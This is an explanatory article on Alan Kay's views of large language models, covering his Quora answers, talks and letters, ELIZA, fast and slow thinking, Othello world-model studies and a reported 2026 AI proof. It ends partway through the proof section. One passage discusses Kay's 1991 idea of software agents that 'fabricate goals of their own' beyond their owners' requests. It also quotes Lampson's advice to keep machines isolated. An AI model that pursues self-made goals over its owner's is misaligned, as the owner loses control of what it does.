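# Alan Kay's Quora answers on large language models and ChatGPT

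## What Kay thought about computers and human minds before ChatGPT

Alan Kay is an American computer scientist whose work in the 1970s shaped the personal computer. He has answered questions on the website Quora since 2016, and since about 2022 some of his answers have been about large language models (LLMs) and chatbots. An LLM is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on an LLM, in November 2022. Kay was 82 at the time and had been writing about computers since the 1960s.

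At Xerox PARC, the photocopier company's research centre in Palo Alto, Kay led the team that developed Smalltalk, a programming language in which everything is an "object" that exchanges messages with others. He had already conceived the Dynabook, a portable computer on which children would learn by making things, and he published the design in 1972. Computer History Museum's *Alan Kay* also credits him with a part in the Alto, the first modern networked personal computer, and Heidelberg Laureate Forum Foundation's *The HLF Portraits* lists him as a 2003 recipient of the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing. People want to know what he thinks of chatbots mostly because of that record, and to a lesser extent because OpenAI (2015) named him as one of five advisers when it announced its founding. The announcement doesn't describe what the advisers did, so it is evidence of an early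 connection but little evidence that he influenced the products.

### Quora as a source

According to Müller-Prove's *Alan Kay Media Center*, a catalogue of Kay's publications and talks, Kay has been on Quora since 25 February 2016 and had written 228 answers by December 2018, or nearly seven a month. He chose which of strangers' questions to answer, so his silence on a topic means very little. Quora answers can also be edited years later, so the original date is a weak guide to when he wrote a particular sentence. Kay also replies to readers' objections in the comments, and those replies often contain part of his argument, which anyone who quotes only the answer will miss.

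Kay had doubts about this kind of forum. In June 2016 he spent most of a day taking questions on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. The blog post *Alan Kay AMA* (2016) had quoted from the session by 22 June. In the thread, *Alan Kay has agreed to do an AMA today*, he posted as alankay and told one questioner that the forum's authoring tools were "not in scale with the needed answers". When somebody suggested a Quora session instead, he replied that Hacker News had a lot more good activity.

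### Agents with goals of their own, 1991

Kay was interested in machines that behave somewhat like minds well before ChatGPT. In September 1991 he published "Computers, Networks and Education" in *Scientific American* (vol. 265, issue 3). According to the magazine's summary, networked computers can enhance learning, but only where the surrounding education encourages students to question "facts" and seek challenges.

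In a passage that Müller-Prove reproduces, Kay expected that the computer's ability to build models would let designers create "mindlike processes" and flexible software "agents". These agents would take on their owners' goals and confer about strategies, and Kay wanted them to ask users questions as well as answer them. By reasoning, they would then "fabricate goals of their own".

Kay's agents are quite different from a chatbot, which can keep up a conversation without pursuing anything for anyone. The agents converse only because they have a job to do and need to find out what their owner wants. Kay also writes about the last step, in which agents make up their own goals, more calmly than most people would today. His sentence could mean that these goals are steps toward what the owner asked for or that they are something looser, and the difference would matter a good deal to the owner.

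### Adapting without noticing, 2016

By 2016 Kay was talking less about what agents might do and more about how media affect people. The first question in the Hacker News session was about addictive devices, and Kay brought up his friend, the media critic Neil Postman, who had advocated teaching children to be "Guerilla Warriors" against the thousands of parties competing for their attention.

When a reader asked for more, Kay explained that human minds adjust to whatever environment they are in, largely without awareness, and reach a "new normal" from which they can hardly see what they have adjusted to. He compared people's craving for news, novelty and surprise to their craving for salt, fat and sugar, which is useful until these things become abundant and companies can load food with them. Companies have likewise loaded the communications channels with news, novelty and surprise. Kay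 traced many of these ideas to earlier media scholars, including Marshall McLuhan.

Another participant in the thread also believed that people adapt to new technology, but drew the opposite conclusion from Kay. Each generation of parents worries about the next technology, this reader argued, and children always adapt. The reader found this reassuring, whereas Kay thought adaptation was how the harm happens, since people who have fully adjusted can no longer notice what they lost. His claim is hard to refute by asking people whether they feel fine, because adapted people will say they do, and this is a weakness of the claim as well as a strength. He offered no measurements in the exchange, so it is probably best to treat the idea as a hypothesis about where to look for damage, and to ask for separate evidence in each case.

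Kay applied the same thought to engineers. He wrote that what matters about a quick hack is whether it resets "normal". He thought it did for most people, who then found it very difficult to think about the actual issues.

A high school teacher then asked which tools could enrich live discussion with students. Kay mostly defended reading. He described texting as a retreat from literacy to oral habits of thought, called this "a disaster", and said students should do much more reading than talking, partly because fluent readers take in words many times faster than listeners do. He recommended *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, for weighing live interaction, "whether with people or computers", against what he called "pondering". When the teacher pressed him on what computers could add, Kay's one example was that even children, given a good programming language, can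 build simulations of complex systems that help them think. By that standard, it would not be enough for a machine to talk well, because the learner has to make something.

### A tutor for programming, 2016

A month later, Kay and four colleagues set out ideas for an automated "intelligent" tutor in *Towards Making a Computer Tutor for Children of All Ages* (Ohshima, Warth et al., 2016). The title echoes that of Kay's 1972 Dynabook paper, "A Personal Computer for Children of All Ages". The group wanted to improve education through computing in general, but aimed this tutor only at computer programming. They called their research and development plan "just a straw-man", said there was a lot of uncertainty, and hoped to start a discussion. The memo is therefore good evidence of what they wanted to build, but doesn't show that anyone could have built it in 2016.

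A related design suggests the kind of help they had in mind. *UIs That Aid Learning and Doing*, from Viewpoints Research Institute, the non-profit Kay founded in 2001, describes a "mentoring" user interface that would guide its users, take advice from them and learn. A teacher might use it to make a learning project in which a child would learn by making a model of an idea. This matches the 2016 standard, because the software would steer the learner toward building something.

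In a Quora answer about the lessons of the Dynabook, quoted on the Japanese web page *アラン・ケイが50年かけて原則だと感じたこと*, Kay looked back "after 50 years" and concluded that his group had expected too much from a better environment alone. He wrote that much of the motivation many children need for deep learning is social and comes especially from adults, and that it fits poorly into media, "even with much better AI than we have today". By this reasoning, an AI tutor could explain everything correctly and still not give a child a reason to learn.

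In an email interview with FactorDaily, an Indian technology publication, when he was 76, Kay distinguished the human brain from the human mind and said that making even a dog's or a cat's mind would be a great breakthrough. He thought AI's funders mostly wanted models that rank with superior human thinking. He expected that some of this thinking "should be doable without recreating human-type minds", because most of it comes from inventions such as science and from the learning they require. But he thought that for people and machines to understand each other, researchers would have to discover and understand many important parts of the human kind of mind, and he saw little interest in that work.

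In the same interview answer, he asked whether intelligence needs "something special" or only the right architecture, meaning the right arrangement of ordinary parts, and he leaned toward architecture. His later doubts about a particular program therefore can't rest on a belief that machines are unable to think in principle. He also called the possibility of thinking machines dangerous, and compared tinkering with the "meta-systems of thought" to tinkering with those of life. Still, he wasn't hostile to the people who were about to try building them. Posting as alankay in June 2016, he had counted Sam Altman, then co-chair of OpenAI, among the "large minded people" with access to funding that might lead to really new ideas.

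### How an LLM produces text

The chatbots of 2022 came by a different route from the one Kay had sketched in 1991. An LLM handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, often at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the whole computation again for the next. The probability of a complete text is the product of the steps:

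$$P(x_1, \dots, x_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

During training, the program is given real text and receives a penalty of $-\ln P$ for each token, where $P$ is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, often billions of them, to lower the average penalty. Developers then usually train the model further to follow instructions, for instance by having people compare its answers and rewarding the kind they prefer.

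Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". A model that has learned the fact will put most of the probability on "Canberra". A weaker one may put a lot on "Sydney", which often appears near "Australia", and the resulting sentence will read just as smoothly. Plausible output is text that reads as if it were right, whether or not it is. Training rewards likely continuations, with no separate term for true ones. But true continuations are often the likely ones, and predicting text well may require a model to keep track of what the text is about. So the training method doesn't settle whether a trained model understands anything.

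### ELIZA, and fast and slow thinking

People credited programs with understanding long before LLMs existed. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, often considered the first chatbot, at MIT in the early 1960s. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) argues that he intended it as a platform for research on conversation between people and machines, including how each side interprets and misinterprets the other, and not as a chatbot. The program searched the user's sentence for keywords, matched the sentence against a pattern, and put pieces of it into a prepared reply, changing "my" to "your". If the sentence contained "my" and "mother", the program might ask to hear more about the user's family. If no keyword matched, it replied with a stock phrase.

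ELIZA's most famous script imitated a psychotherapist. According to Shrager, Weizenbaum chose this setting because the program's ignorance would not spoil the illusion. If a psychiatrist asks a patient to talk about the fishing fleet in San Francisco, nobody wonders why the psychiatrist doesn't already know about it.

The illusion worked better than Weizenbaum liked. He reported in 1966 that some users were very hard to convince that they were not dealing with a human. In a book ten years later, he recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, began to converse with it and soon asked him to leave the room. These are one man's recollections, not a controlled experiment, but they gave rise to the term "ELIZA effect" for the tendency to credit a program with understanding because it converses. The effect shows that users' feeling of being understood is poor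 evidence that a program understands them, but it doesn't settle whether a much more capable program might.

Kahneman's book, which Kay recommended to the teacher, provides terms for explaining why this happens. System 1 is his label for fast, automatic thinking, such as hearing from a friend's first word on the phone that she is annoyed. System 2 is slow, effortful thinking, such as filling in a tax form. The labels describe ways of thinking, not separate parts of the brain. People can use slow thinking to check a first impression, but this takes effort, and they usually accept the impression, especially when the words are easy to take in. A reply that sounds attentive is enough to create the impression that someone is listening. Weizenbaum's secretary still wanted privacy even though she had every reason to know that no one was listening.

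## The Quora answers on chatbots, from 2022

Kay's answers about current AI are hard to find outside Quora, because the site opts out of the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine. Quora's explanation, reproduced in Willison (2024), is that people must be able to delete or anonymise old answers when they change jobs or change their minds. Müller-Prove's catalogue, last updated in May 2026, links to individual answers on the Dynabook and on Xerox PARC but to none on LLMs. It includes very few answers on any subject, so the absence of LLM links is weak evidence about how many he wrote. Kay's answers about ChatGPT itself were not available, so the argument about understanding below is a position to test, and no step in it should be attributed to him.

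In the forum thread *Does anyone know if there's a way to contact Alan Kay directly*, one participant complained that any conversation with Kay on Quora has to happen under a specific answer to a specific question, where it is hard to supply context and other people can interfere. The same participant quoted Kay as saying that Quora "is not the right-sized medium". Kay had told Hacker News something similar about its authoring tools in 2016.

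### The "AI command line", May 2026

On a forum, a reader posted the opening of one of Kay's answers about current AI. In that answer, written on 26 May 2026, Kay considered whether an "AI command line" could replace the windows, icons and menus of the graphical user interface (GUI), which he helped to develop, as the main way people use computers. The questioner asked people to disregard the technology's present state and assume it would improve.

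Kay thought most people could answer this for themselves if they looked at it from several angles, and he offered one. People perceive, know and learn in many ways, he wrote, including through touch, sound, vision, symbolic representations and abstract languages. He then cited Ivan Sutherland, the inventor of interactive computer graphics, who argued in the mid-1960s that "the ultimate display" should handle every kind of human input and output. Sutherland's essay ends with a room in which the computer controls matter itself, so that a displayed chair would be good enough to sit in and a displayed bullet would kill.

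The essay also contains a more practical idea that fits Kay's point well. People know from experience how objects fall but have no such feel for the forces on charged particles, and Sutherland thought a computer display could give them one. Someone who drags a simulated charge around and watches the others move learns something that even a good paragraph about charges would have trouble conveying.

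This objection would apply even to a program that understood everything, because the limit is in the channel between program and person. That makes it different from the familiar objection that chatbots don't understand, and it should remain relevant longer than complaints about errors, which a later model may fix. But it applies only when language is the *only* channel. If a user types a request and the AI builds a simulation to play with, the user gets most of what Kay was asking for, and the command line is just how the user asks for it. A defender of the command line could also say that a lot of computer use is reading and writing anyway. In the posted part of the answer, Kay doesn't address either reply or discuss whether AI understands anything.

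### From plausible text to "no understanding"

The familiar objection runs roughly like this:

1. Developers train an LLM to produce likely text.
2. Likely text can be false, and it reads just as well when it is.
3. So fluent output is no sign that the program understands what it has written.
4. Understanding takes something that text alone can't supply.
5. An LLM has only text, so it doesn't understand.

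The first step is a fair description of the initial training, though it leaves out the later training on people's preferences. There were many early examples of the second. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that Vint Cerf, one of the designers of the internet, had asked ChatGPT for his own biography and that it "got a bunch of things wrong". Cerf compared the program to a salad shooter, a kitchen gadget that slices vegetables into a bowl, because it mixes facts together without knowing any better. His example shows that a smooth biography can be wrong, but it doesn't show much about understanding, since human biographers also make mistakes. It also doesn't show how often later models make them.

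The third step is where most of the interest lies, and a little probability helps. Let $U$ mean that an author understands the subject and $F$ that the text is fluent. Then

$$\frac{P(U \mid F)}{P(\text{not } U \mid F)} = \frac{P(F \mid U)}{P(F \mid \text{not } U)} \times \frac{P(U)}{P(\text{not } U)}$$

Fluency is evidence of understanding only to the extent that authors who understand a subject are more likely to write fluently about it than authors who don't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of people who understand a subject can write fluently about it, and 20% of people who don't understand it can too. A reader who starts out undecided should then be 80% confident that the author understands the subject after reading a fluent page. If the figures are 95% and 90%, the reader should be about 51% confident. On this view, readers still judge chatbots by their fluency, a habit that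 worked tolerably well with human authors but hardly works at all with chatbots.

The problem with the 90% figure is that it depends on the assumption that a program without understanding could be almost as fluent as one with it, on whatever subjects people bring up. ELIZA managed a few exchanges without understanding, but it could not have passed for an expert on tax law. LLMs are the only programs that are fluent about nearly everything, and the two sides dispute whether they lack understanding. So anyone who uses the third step to show that LLMs don't understand has assumed a good part of the conclusion.

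The argument is much better supported if $U$ means "this statement is true", because people can get the figure by checking statements and counting how many of the false ones read well, without settling any philosophical questions. This weaker version is enough for most practical purposes.

This still doesn't show that LLMs lack understanding, because something can be a poor sign of understanding without being a sign that understanding is absent. That claim needs the fourth step, which an article in Skeptic argues for. In a dictionary, the entry for "body" leads to "physical", which leads to "material", which leads back to "physical". Someone who had only the dictionary would follow these loops forever without learning what any of the words refer to. The article calls this the "chatbot bubble"; philosophers call it the symbol grounding problem.

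This is a good argument about dictionaries, but an LLM's training text also contains directions, recipes, arguments, and reports of what happened when somebody dropped something. The relations among these may narrow down what the words can be about, much as a person blind from birth can learn a lot about colour from other people's talk. We can't tell from the loops alone how far this goes, and it remains an open question.

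The same article compares a chatbot to a printer that prints "thank you" on a customer's receipt. The comparison shows that a polite phrase doesn't prove gratitude. But the printer prints its thanks whatever the customer bought, while a chatbot's reply depends on the details of the question, which is why people wonder whether it understands.

The fifth step is weaker now because many chatbots train on images as well as text, and some can run programs and use the output. If a critic replies that images and program output are only more data, then the critic's real objection wasn't that chatbots learn from text alone.

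Much also depends on what "understanding" means. In the dictionary argument, it means connecting words to things. Others mean the conscious experience of grasping something, which no test of output could establish. A third meaning is the ability to build a working model of a subject and apply it to new cases. This is close to what Kay wanted from children who program simulations, although he may not consider it enough for machines. Its advantage is that programs can be tested for it, and a program can do better in some subjects than in others.

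### Whose thinking is fast?

Writers apply Kahneman's System 1 and System 2 both to people using chatbots and to the chatbots themselves. In *Thinking fast and faster?*, Moriarity (2025) describes talking to ChatGPT or Claude as an exercise in System 1, like scrolling through TikTok, and finds it ironic that people are working so hard to teach LLMs to use System 2. In Antikythera's *Generality*, a chapter on machine and human reasoning, a chatbot that answers at once resembles System 1, and one that first writes out intermediate steps works more like System 2.

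A puzzle from Kahneman's book illustrates the difference between a chatbot's error and its user's. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The ball costs 5 cents. A chatbot that answers "10 cents" has made something like a System 1 error, and a user who accepts that answer without checking has made one too. Either error can happen without the other. A user who accepts "5 cents" without checking has been just as careless and got the right answer by luck.

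Researchers can test the claim about machines by giving a model such puzzles with and without intermediate steps and counting the errors. Testing the claim about users would take a separate experiment, in which researchers show people right and wrong answers in equally smooth prose and see who notices the wrong ones, and whether more time or a reward for accuracy helps.

The remedies differ as well. Getting the model to write out its steps may well reduce its errors, but it could make users less careful. Checking is less likely to find a mistake when mistakes are rare, and people may accept a page of orderly reasoning because it is fluent, just as they accepted the short answer. The analogy also fits the machine less well. People avoid slow thinking because it is tiring. Extra steps take an LLM more computing time, but nobody has shown that they take effort.

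When Kay recommended Kahneman's book to a teacher in 2016, he was concerned with the person in the conversation and whether live interaction leaves time to ponder. That is some reason to expect him to make the claim about users, but it can't establish how he applied Kahneman to ChatGPT six or more years later.

### Uses, dangers and who bears them

If fluency is a poor guide to truth, a chatbot is most useful where its user can easily check the result or where truth hardly matters. A programmer can run the code, and someone who wants ten names for a boat only needs to like one. The danger is greatest when a mistake would be serious and the user can't spot it.

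Cerf's biography is a good example because he was better placed than anyone to notice its errors, while a student reading the same page would have had no reason to doubt it. This is a problem for teaching with chatbots, since learners gain the most from good explanations but are the least able to recognise bad ones. Teachers and textbooks are also wrong at times, and learners rely on them anyway, so the objection isn't decisive. Its strength depends on how often each source is wrong and whether anyone corrects the errors.

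An older Quora answer by Kay suggests a danger to more than the individual user. He was answering a question about his praise of the programming language Lisp, and a blogger had quoted from the answer by May 2020. Kay replied to people who trust "the test of time" that Darwinian processes only match things to their surroundings, so poor surroundings produce poor matches. If most computer people lack understanding and knowledge, he wrote, what they select will be lacking too.

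Kay was writing about programming languages and did not extend the argument to chatbots himself, but the extension is natural. A chatbot's popularity would then show that it suits its users, including whatever they fail to notice. Training on people's preferences is an even more direct selection process, because raters will reward a plausible error they can't spot. Developers can improve the selection by hiring expert raters, or by rewarding results that a computer can check, such as code that passes its tests. This is harder for questions about history or politics, where no such test exists. The users asking those questions are also voters, and Kay has long worried about how media affect them. In an interview that Notion published, he called television the worst thing anyone could invent for democracy.

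## Kay's talks, interviews and letters, 2024 to 2026

Kay made the remark about television in a 2021 interview with Zuegel, *Alan Kay on the context and catalysts of personal computing*. The interview took place more than a year before ChatGPT was released, and Kay doesn't discuss AI in it. It is still the best place to start, because he explains which media he thinks help people think, and he uses much of the same reasoning later when he talks about AI.

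### Media for slow thinking, 2021

Kay complained that television requires no learning and appeals to feelings and personality. He called it "the stained glass window of the 20th century". Someone who wants justice can look at a window showing a sinner being punished, and on a more forgiving day can look at a different one. People don't mind that the two windows conflict, because they judge each by how well it suits their mood. He said proverbs work the same way, citing "absence makes the heart grow fonder" and its opposite, "out of sight, out of mind".

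This is easier to spot in writing. Kay told a legend about the lawgiver Solon, who had the Athenians write their principles on the walls of their buildings. Once people could compare the principles, they noticed that many of them cancelled out. The legend illustrates how comparison becomes easier when sentences are written down. Kay thought page numbers, which came some decades after the printing press, helped in a similar way, because an author could refer back to an earlier passage and a reader could check it.

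Kay also said that speakers get upset if a listener stops to think for five minutes about something interesting they said, but that he does this constantly when he reads. Reading lets people take in an idea without having to respond to it. He connected this to Kahneman's book, asking which "modes" allow people to think slowly "rather than to think reactively". His example of reactive thinking was television news, which mostly shows one more murder or corrupt politician, in categories viewers already understand. Thirty seconds on calculus would fail, he said, because calculus really is new to most viewers and they would need training to follow it.

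The two kinds of media don't correspond neatly to writing and talk, as Kay's own stories about Xerox PARC show. When a quarrel there turned personal, Bob Taylor, who managed the computer scientists, would call for a "type two argument", in which each person had to state the other's position until the other agreed that the statement was accurate. Kay recalled that this took forever. This simple rule produced slow thinking in the middle of a conversation. People also read plenty of text about as reactively as they watch the news.

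Kay didn't apply any of this to chatbots in the interview, but they are a mixed case. The user can take five minutes or a week to respond, so the social pressure Kay disliked is gone, and the user can scroll back and compare earlier replies. But each reply comes within seconds and responds to whatever the user just typed, and the easiest thing to do next is to type something else. Kay said that oral storytellers never tell a story the same way twice. Chatbots have some of the same problem, because two people who ask the same question may get different texts, which leaves them no common edition with page numbers to argue over. For a user who takes no special care, a chatbot is probably better than television for slow thinking but worse than a book.

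Kay's criticism of the city-building game *SimCity* is relevant to the use of AI in schools. He told its makers, Maxis, that the game was "anti-educational" despite its educational awards, because children could neither see the simulation's rules nor change them. An LLM is at least as opaque, but it can write a small simulation with rules that a child can read and alter. Kay wanted children to make games that required them to understand something fundamental, "and not just copy the code to do it". A chatbot makes copying much easier, so how much children learn depends a lot on how much of the building they do themselves.

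### Wisdom and scale, 2024 and 2025

Kay told Zuegel that people handle changes of scale badly. He imagined giving a cave person a spear with a million times the power. Without training to match, he thought, the result would be much worse than a million bad cave people with ordinary spears. Even a small change of scale can alter what people perceive. A viewer sees separate pictures at two per second, but a tenfold increase to twenty per second fuses them into a movie.

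In February 2024 Kay gave a guest lecture to students at UCLA. The timed notes in *Alan Kay on Simplicity* (2024) mention an early computer graphics display, Douglas Engelbart's work on interactive computing and the politics of education, which suggests that the lecture was mostly about computing and its history. In a forum discussion of the lecture, a participant called Stefan quoted Kay's line "Wisdom requires a lot more context than building" and introduced it as the problem with AI "and technology in general". Stefan made the connection to AI, and it isn't clear from the line alone whether Kay had AI in mind.

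Kay developed the thought in a letter for the Steve Jobs Archive, dated London, 18 July 2025, after being asked what advice he would give a young creator. He writes about technology in general and never names AI. He argues that humans "don't scale well", especially in matching ideas to wisdom. Mathematics, science and industry have multiplied people's powers by factors of billions, he says, but people still deal with waste, power and slow changes using the brains of their cave ancestors. They have replaced the club with the Tomahawk missile and made the whole planet their garbage dump. People have long lied for gain, and their lies now travel over a worldwide network that large civilisations can't cope with.

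The part about lying is the most relevant to chatbots. An LLM makes plausible lies easier to write, which would worsen the problem Kay describes. A chatbot can also give a user a false answer when nobody meant to deceive anyone or stood to gain. Teaching people to suspect a speaker's motives helps against deliberate lies but does little about these unintended errors.

Kay concludes that society can't let industry simply scale powerful technologies exponentially, and that people must ask "Should we?" and "How should we?" as well as "Can we?". He uses "scaling" to mean increases in how powerful a technology is and how far it spreads, whereas in discussions of AI the word usually means training larger models on more data. A company could stop making its models larger and still be scaling in Kay's sense by putting its current model into every school.

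Kay thinks technology should be "safe enough", and he applies this standard to the combination of humans and technologies. Testing a chatbot on its own therefore can't show that it meets the standard, because the same program might be safe enough for accountants but not for lonely teenagers. But Kay doesn't say how safe is enough. He wants the combination to be stable enough for progress without ending adventure, and people on nearly every side of a dispute about a new technology could claim to want that.

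It is also unclear who should ask "Should we?". The letter is addressed to an individual, who can decline to build something, but a competitor may then build it. Kay's answer is mainly education. He thinks creators have a duty to help society understand the implications of what they make, and says he would now put at least ten times as much effort as he did into helping schools and companies understand. He also wants each new generation educated well enough to deal with the issues in a democracy. This seems right, but schooling a generation takes decades and software can spread in months, so education alone would probably come too late for any particular product.

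### The Royal Society talk, October 2025

On 2 October 2025, eleven weeks after the letter, Kay spoke about AI directly in "Re-minding and Re-asking about Humans and Thought", the opening keynote of a meeting at the Royal Society in London. The meeting marked 75 years since Alan Turing's paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", which replaced the question of whether machines can think with whether a machine could pass for a human in conversation. The University of Southampton's *Web Science Institute celebrates 75 years of the Turing Test* (2025) puts the audience at over 175 in the room and over 1,000 online.

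Kay organised the event with Wendy Hall, who directs the Web Science Institute, according to *The Grand AGI Delusion* by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of LLMs. The gathering was fairly sceptical. Marcus gave the second keynote, and few of the speakers came from industry. Most of what follows comes from attendees' paraphrases, so it is better evidence of Kay's themes than of his exact wording.

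According to malm, in *75 Years of the Turing Test*, Kay began by saying that Turing disliked the theatre because it was illusory. Kay found this ironic, since people go to the theatre because they love being fooled. He added that the brain makes up its picture of the outside world anyway, so delusion is the normal human state. Intersticia's *Turing @75* (2025) concludes from this that Turing's test measures how well a machine deceives people, which is not necessarily a measure of its intelligence.

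Kay also used Kahneman's idea of fast and slow thinking, in the way his 2016 advice to the teacher suggested he might. According to Ball, in *Was the Turing Test always meaningless?*, Kay used it to explain why people see minds in mindless things. In the next keynote, Marcus applied the same labels to the machines rather than the people who use them, with LLMs as System 1 and older, rule-based AI as System 2.

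Ball's example is a marionette, whose gestures move people even though they know, with the slow mind, that it is only blocks of wood. This differs from the bat-and-ball puzzle, where anyone who does the sum gives up the wrong answer. If chatbots are like marionettes, a notice saying "this is only a program" won't stop people from feeling that someone is there, but it might still affect what they do. Theatregoers who weep at a murder don't call the police, because they know they are in a theatre, and the stage and curtain help to remind them. A chatbot that drafts a user's tax letter in the morning and consoles the same user at night has no similar reminder.

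Kay cited Weizenbaum's ELIZA as evidence. Communications of the ACM's *Why It’s Time to Sunset the Turing Test* quotes him as saying that Weizenbaum, whom he knew, was shocked to find that brief exposure to a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Weizenbaum had used almost the same words in his 1976 book, so Kay's recollection adds little to the evidence from the 1960s. But Kay also made a point about scale. In malm's account, today's chatbots differ from ELIZA in the "staggering industrial scale" on which people now encounter them. This applies the argument of the July letter to chatbots. The argument doesn't depend on whether LLMs understand anything, since even a program that fools one user in a thousand becomes a public problem once hundreds of millions of people use it.

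Kay's main concern, by the same account, was safety, and he cited Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments. In the 1960s Milgram had an experimenter tell volunteers to give another person what they believed were electric shocks, and in the best-known version about two thirds gave the highest voltage. Obeying in this way is different from being fooled, since the volunteers often doubted that they were doing right. How well the result applies to chatbots is also uncertain. When the experimenter left the room and gave his orders by telephone, only about a fifth of volunteers continued to the highest voltage, and using a chatbot is more like taking orders by telephone. On the other hand, users choose to consult a chatbot and may already regard it as an expert.

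His remedies were partly about method. He argued that people can invent ways of acting that are smarter than they are, and that science is a special kind of artificial intelligence they have already made. In 2021 he had similarly described civilisation to Zuegel as a set of processes for getting around what is wrong with human brains. The Royal Society's motto, *Nullius in verba*, roughly "take nobody's word for it", is good advice for anyone reading a chatbot's answer. But it is hard to follow, because nobody can check everything and people mostly consult a chatbot to save themselves the work.

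Kay therefore also called for a kind of Hippocratic oath for engineers. Intersticia took his key message to be that people who build between the real and the imagined should be as accountable for their work as people who build physical structures. The same notes include a line from Butler Lampson, a colleague of Kay's at Xerox PARC: "Start the machines in bottles and keep them there." Lampson's advice to keep the machines isolated is much stricter than an oath, because an engineer could keep an oath and still release a chatbot to the public. Either Kay or the musician Peter Gabriel also raised the idea of copying the International Civil Aviation Organization, which got about 190 countries to agree on airline safety. The report in Communications of the ACM leaves it unclear which of them it was.

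In malm's summary, Kay holds that chatbots present illusions through technology that is "fundamentally not intelligent", and that people should worry about human power, reach and blindness, "not the AI". The first claim is about current systems, so it is compatible with his earlier view that the right architecture might produce intelligence. The only argument for the claim in any of the accounts is that people are easily fooled, which shows just that impressions are unreliable. He was blunter about the Turing test, saying that Turing's paper "really needed a fairly short half life".

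The second half leaves out that a program that takes actions can do harm without fooling anybody. At the same meeting, Marcus described a self-driving car that hit a jet parked at an airport because its training hadn't covered avoiding vehicles of that kind. Kay could fairly call this human blindness too, since people were responsible for putting the car there, but preventing the next collision requires finding out what the car can and can't recognise, and studying human gullibility won't help with that. Kay seems to have had some of this in mind, since he ended with a joke about how coding had changed over his career and a warning that more is better until it isn't. malm didn't think it was funny once such software goes into critical systems.

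In February 2026 the university published a position paper, Hawes (2026), in *Celebrating the 75th Anniversary of the Turing Test*. The paper draws on the meeting but credits its insights to the speakers as a group. As of 10 May, Müller-Prove had listed no talks or interviews by Kay for the year. Kay's Quora answer on the "AI command line" appeared on 26 May.

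## How the claims fare against the evidence, 2022 to 2026

It is hard to tell from talking to LLMs whether they understand anything, because the two sides disagree about what fluent replies show. Some researchers have instead looked inside small models trained on a subject so simple that everyone knows what there is to understand.

### A network that learned a board from lists of moves

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) used the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board, and a disc that traps a line of the opponent's discs turns them to the player's own colour. The researchers trained a network of the same type as an LLM on 20 million randomly generated games, each written as a list of squares, without giving it the rules or any description of the board. After training, the move it ranked most likely to come next was illegal only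 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before.

Memorization alone can't explain this. The researchers also trained a network on data that left out every game starting with one of the opening moves, which removed a quarter of the tree of possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

To test whether the network kept track of the board, the researchers built a "probe", a small separate program that predicts from the network's internal numbers whether each square is empty, black or white. The best probe was wrong about 1.7% of squares. The same kind of probe was wrong about 26.2% when used on an untrained network.

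A probe can show that information is present without showing that the network uses it. So the researchers changed the network's internal numbers until the probe's output showed a different state for one square, then checked whether the network predicted the legal moves for the altered board. Over 1,000 ordinary positions, it averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 for its original predictions. Over another 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59. The results on impossible positions are probably the best evidence in the paper, because nothing like those positions was in the training data.

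One objection is that the probe was itself a small neural network and might have computed the board state itself. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) largely answers this by showing that a much simpler probe, which only adds up weighted numbers, also works well if the discs are labelled "mine" and "my opponent's" instead of black and white. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including versions of Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' internal features to the board, and found that the models had learned very similar features.

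The AI researcher Andrew Ng finds the Othello work compelling. In *Does AI Understand the World?* he says he has little doubt that LLMs trained on human text also build world models, and he is comfortable saying that they understand the world to some extent. He also considers the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese Room", in which a person who knows no Chinese handles Chinese text by following a rulebook. Ng gives the usual reply that the person, rulebook and paper together might understand Chinese, just as a brain can understand things that no single neuron does.

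Going from Othello to ordinary text is a big step, though, because a list of moves completely determines the board, while text about the world leaves most things out and gets some of the rest wrong. The experiment refutes the general argument that a program trained only to predict sequences can't form a model of whatever produced them, but it provides little evidence about how good a chatbot's model of tax law is. Searle could also accept all the results without giving up his argument, since a rulebook can contain a picture of a board.

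### A correct proof that experts found unreadable

A much harder test came in October 2026, when OpenAI published its AI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether $n$ switches can be set to satisfy every rule on a list. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and is satisfied if at least one of the three is in its named position. Trying all the settings takes about $2^n$ steps. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that no method can do fundamentally better, meaning that for some constant $c > 0$, every algorithm needs time $2^{cn}$.

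As Lance Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's paper gives an algorithm that needs at most about $2^{C\varepsilon(n)n}$ steps, where $C$ is a constant and

$$\varepsilon(n) = \frac{\log\log n}{\sqrt{\log n}}$$

The full bound also has a factor that depends on the number of rules, but that factor grows too slowly to matter here. Since $\varepsilon(n)$ shrinks toward zero as $n$ grows, the algorithm eventually takes less than $2^{cn}$ time for every positive $c$, so the hypothesis is false. OpenAI also supplied a proof of a slightly weaker bound, written for the proof checker Lean. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows, however elegant the wording.

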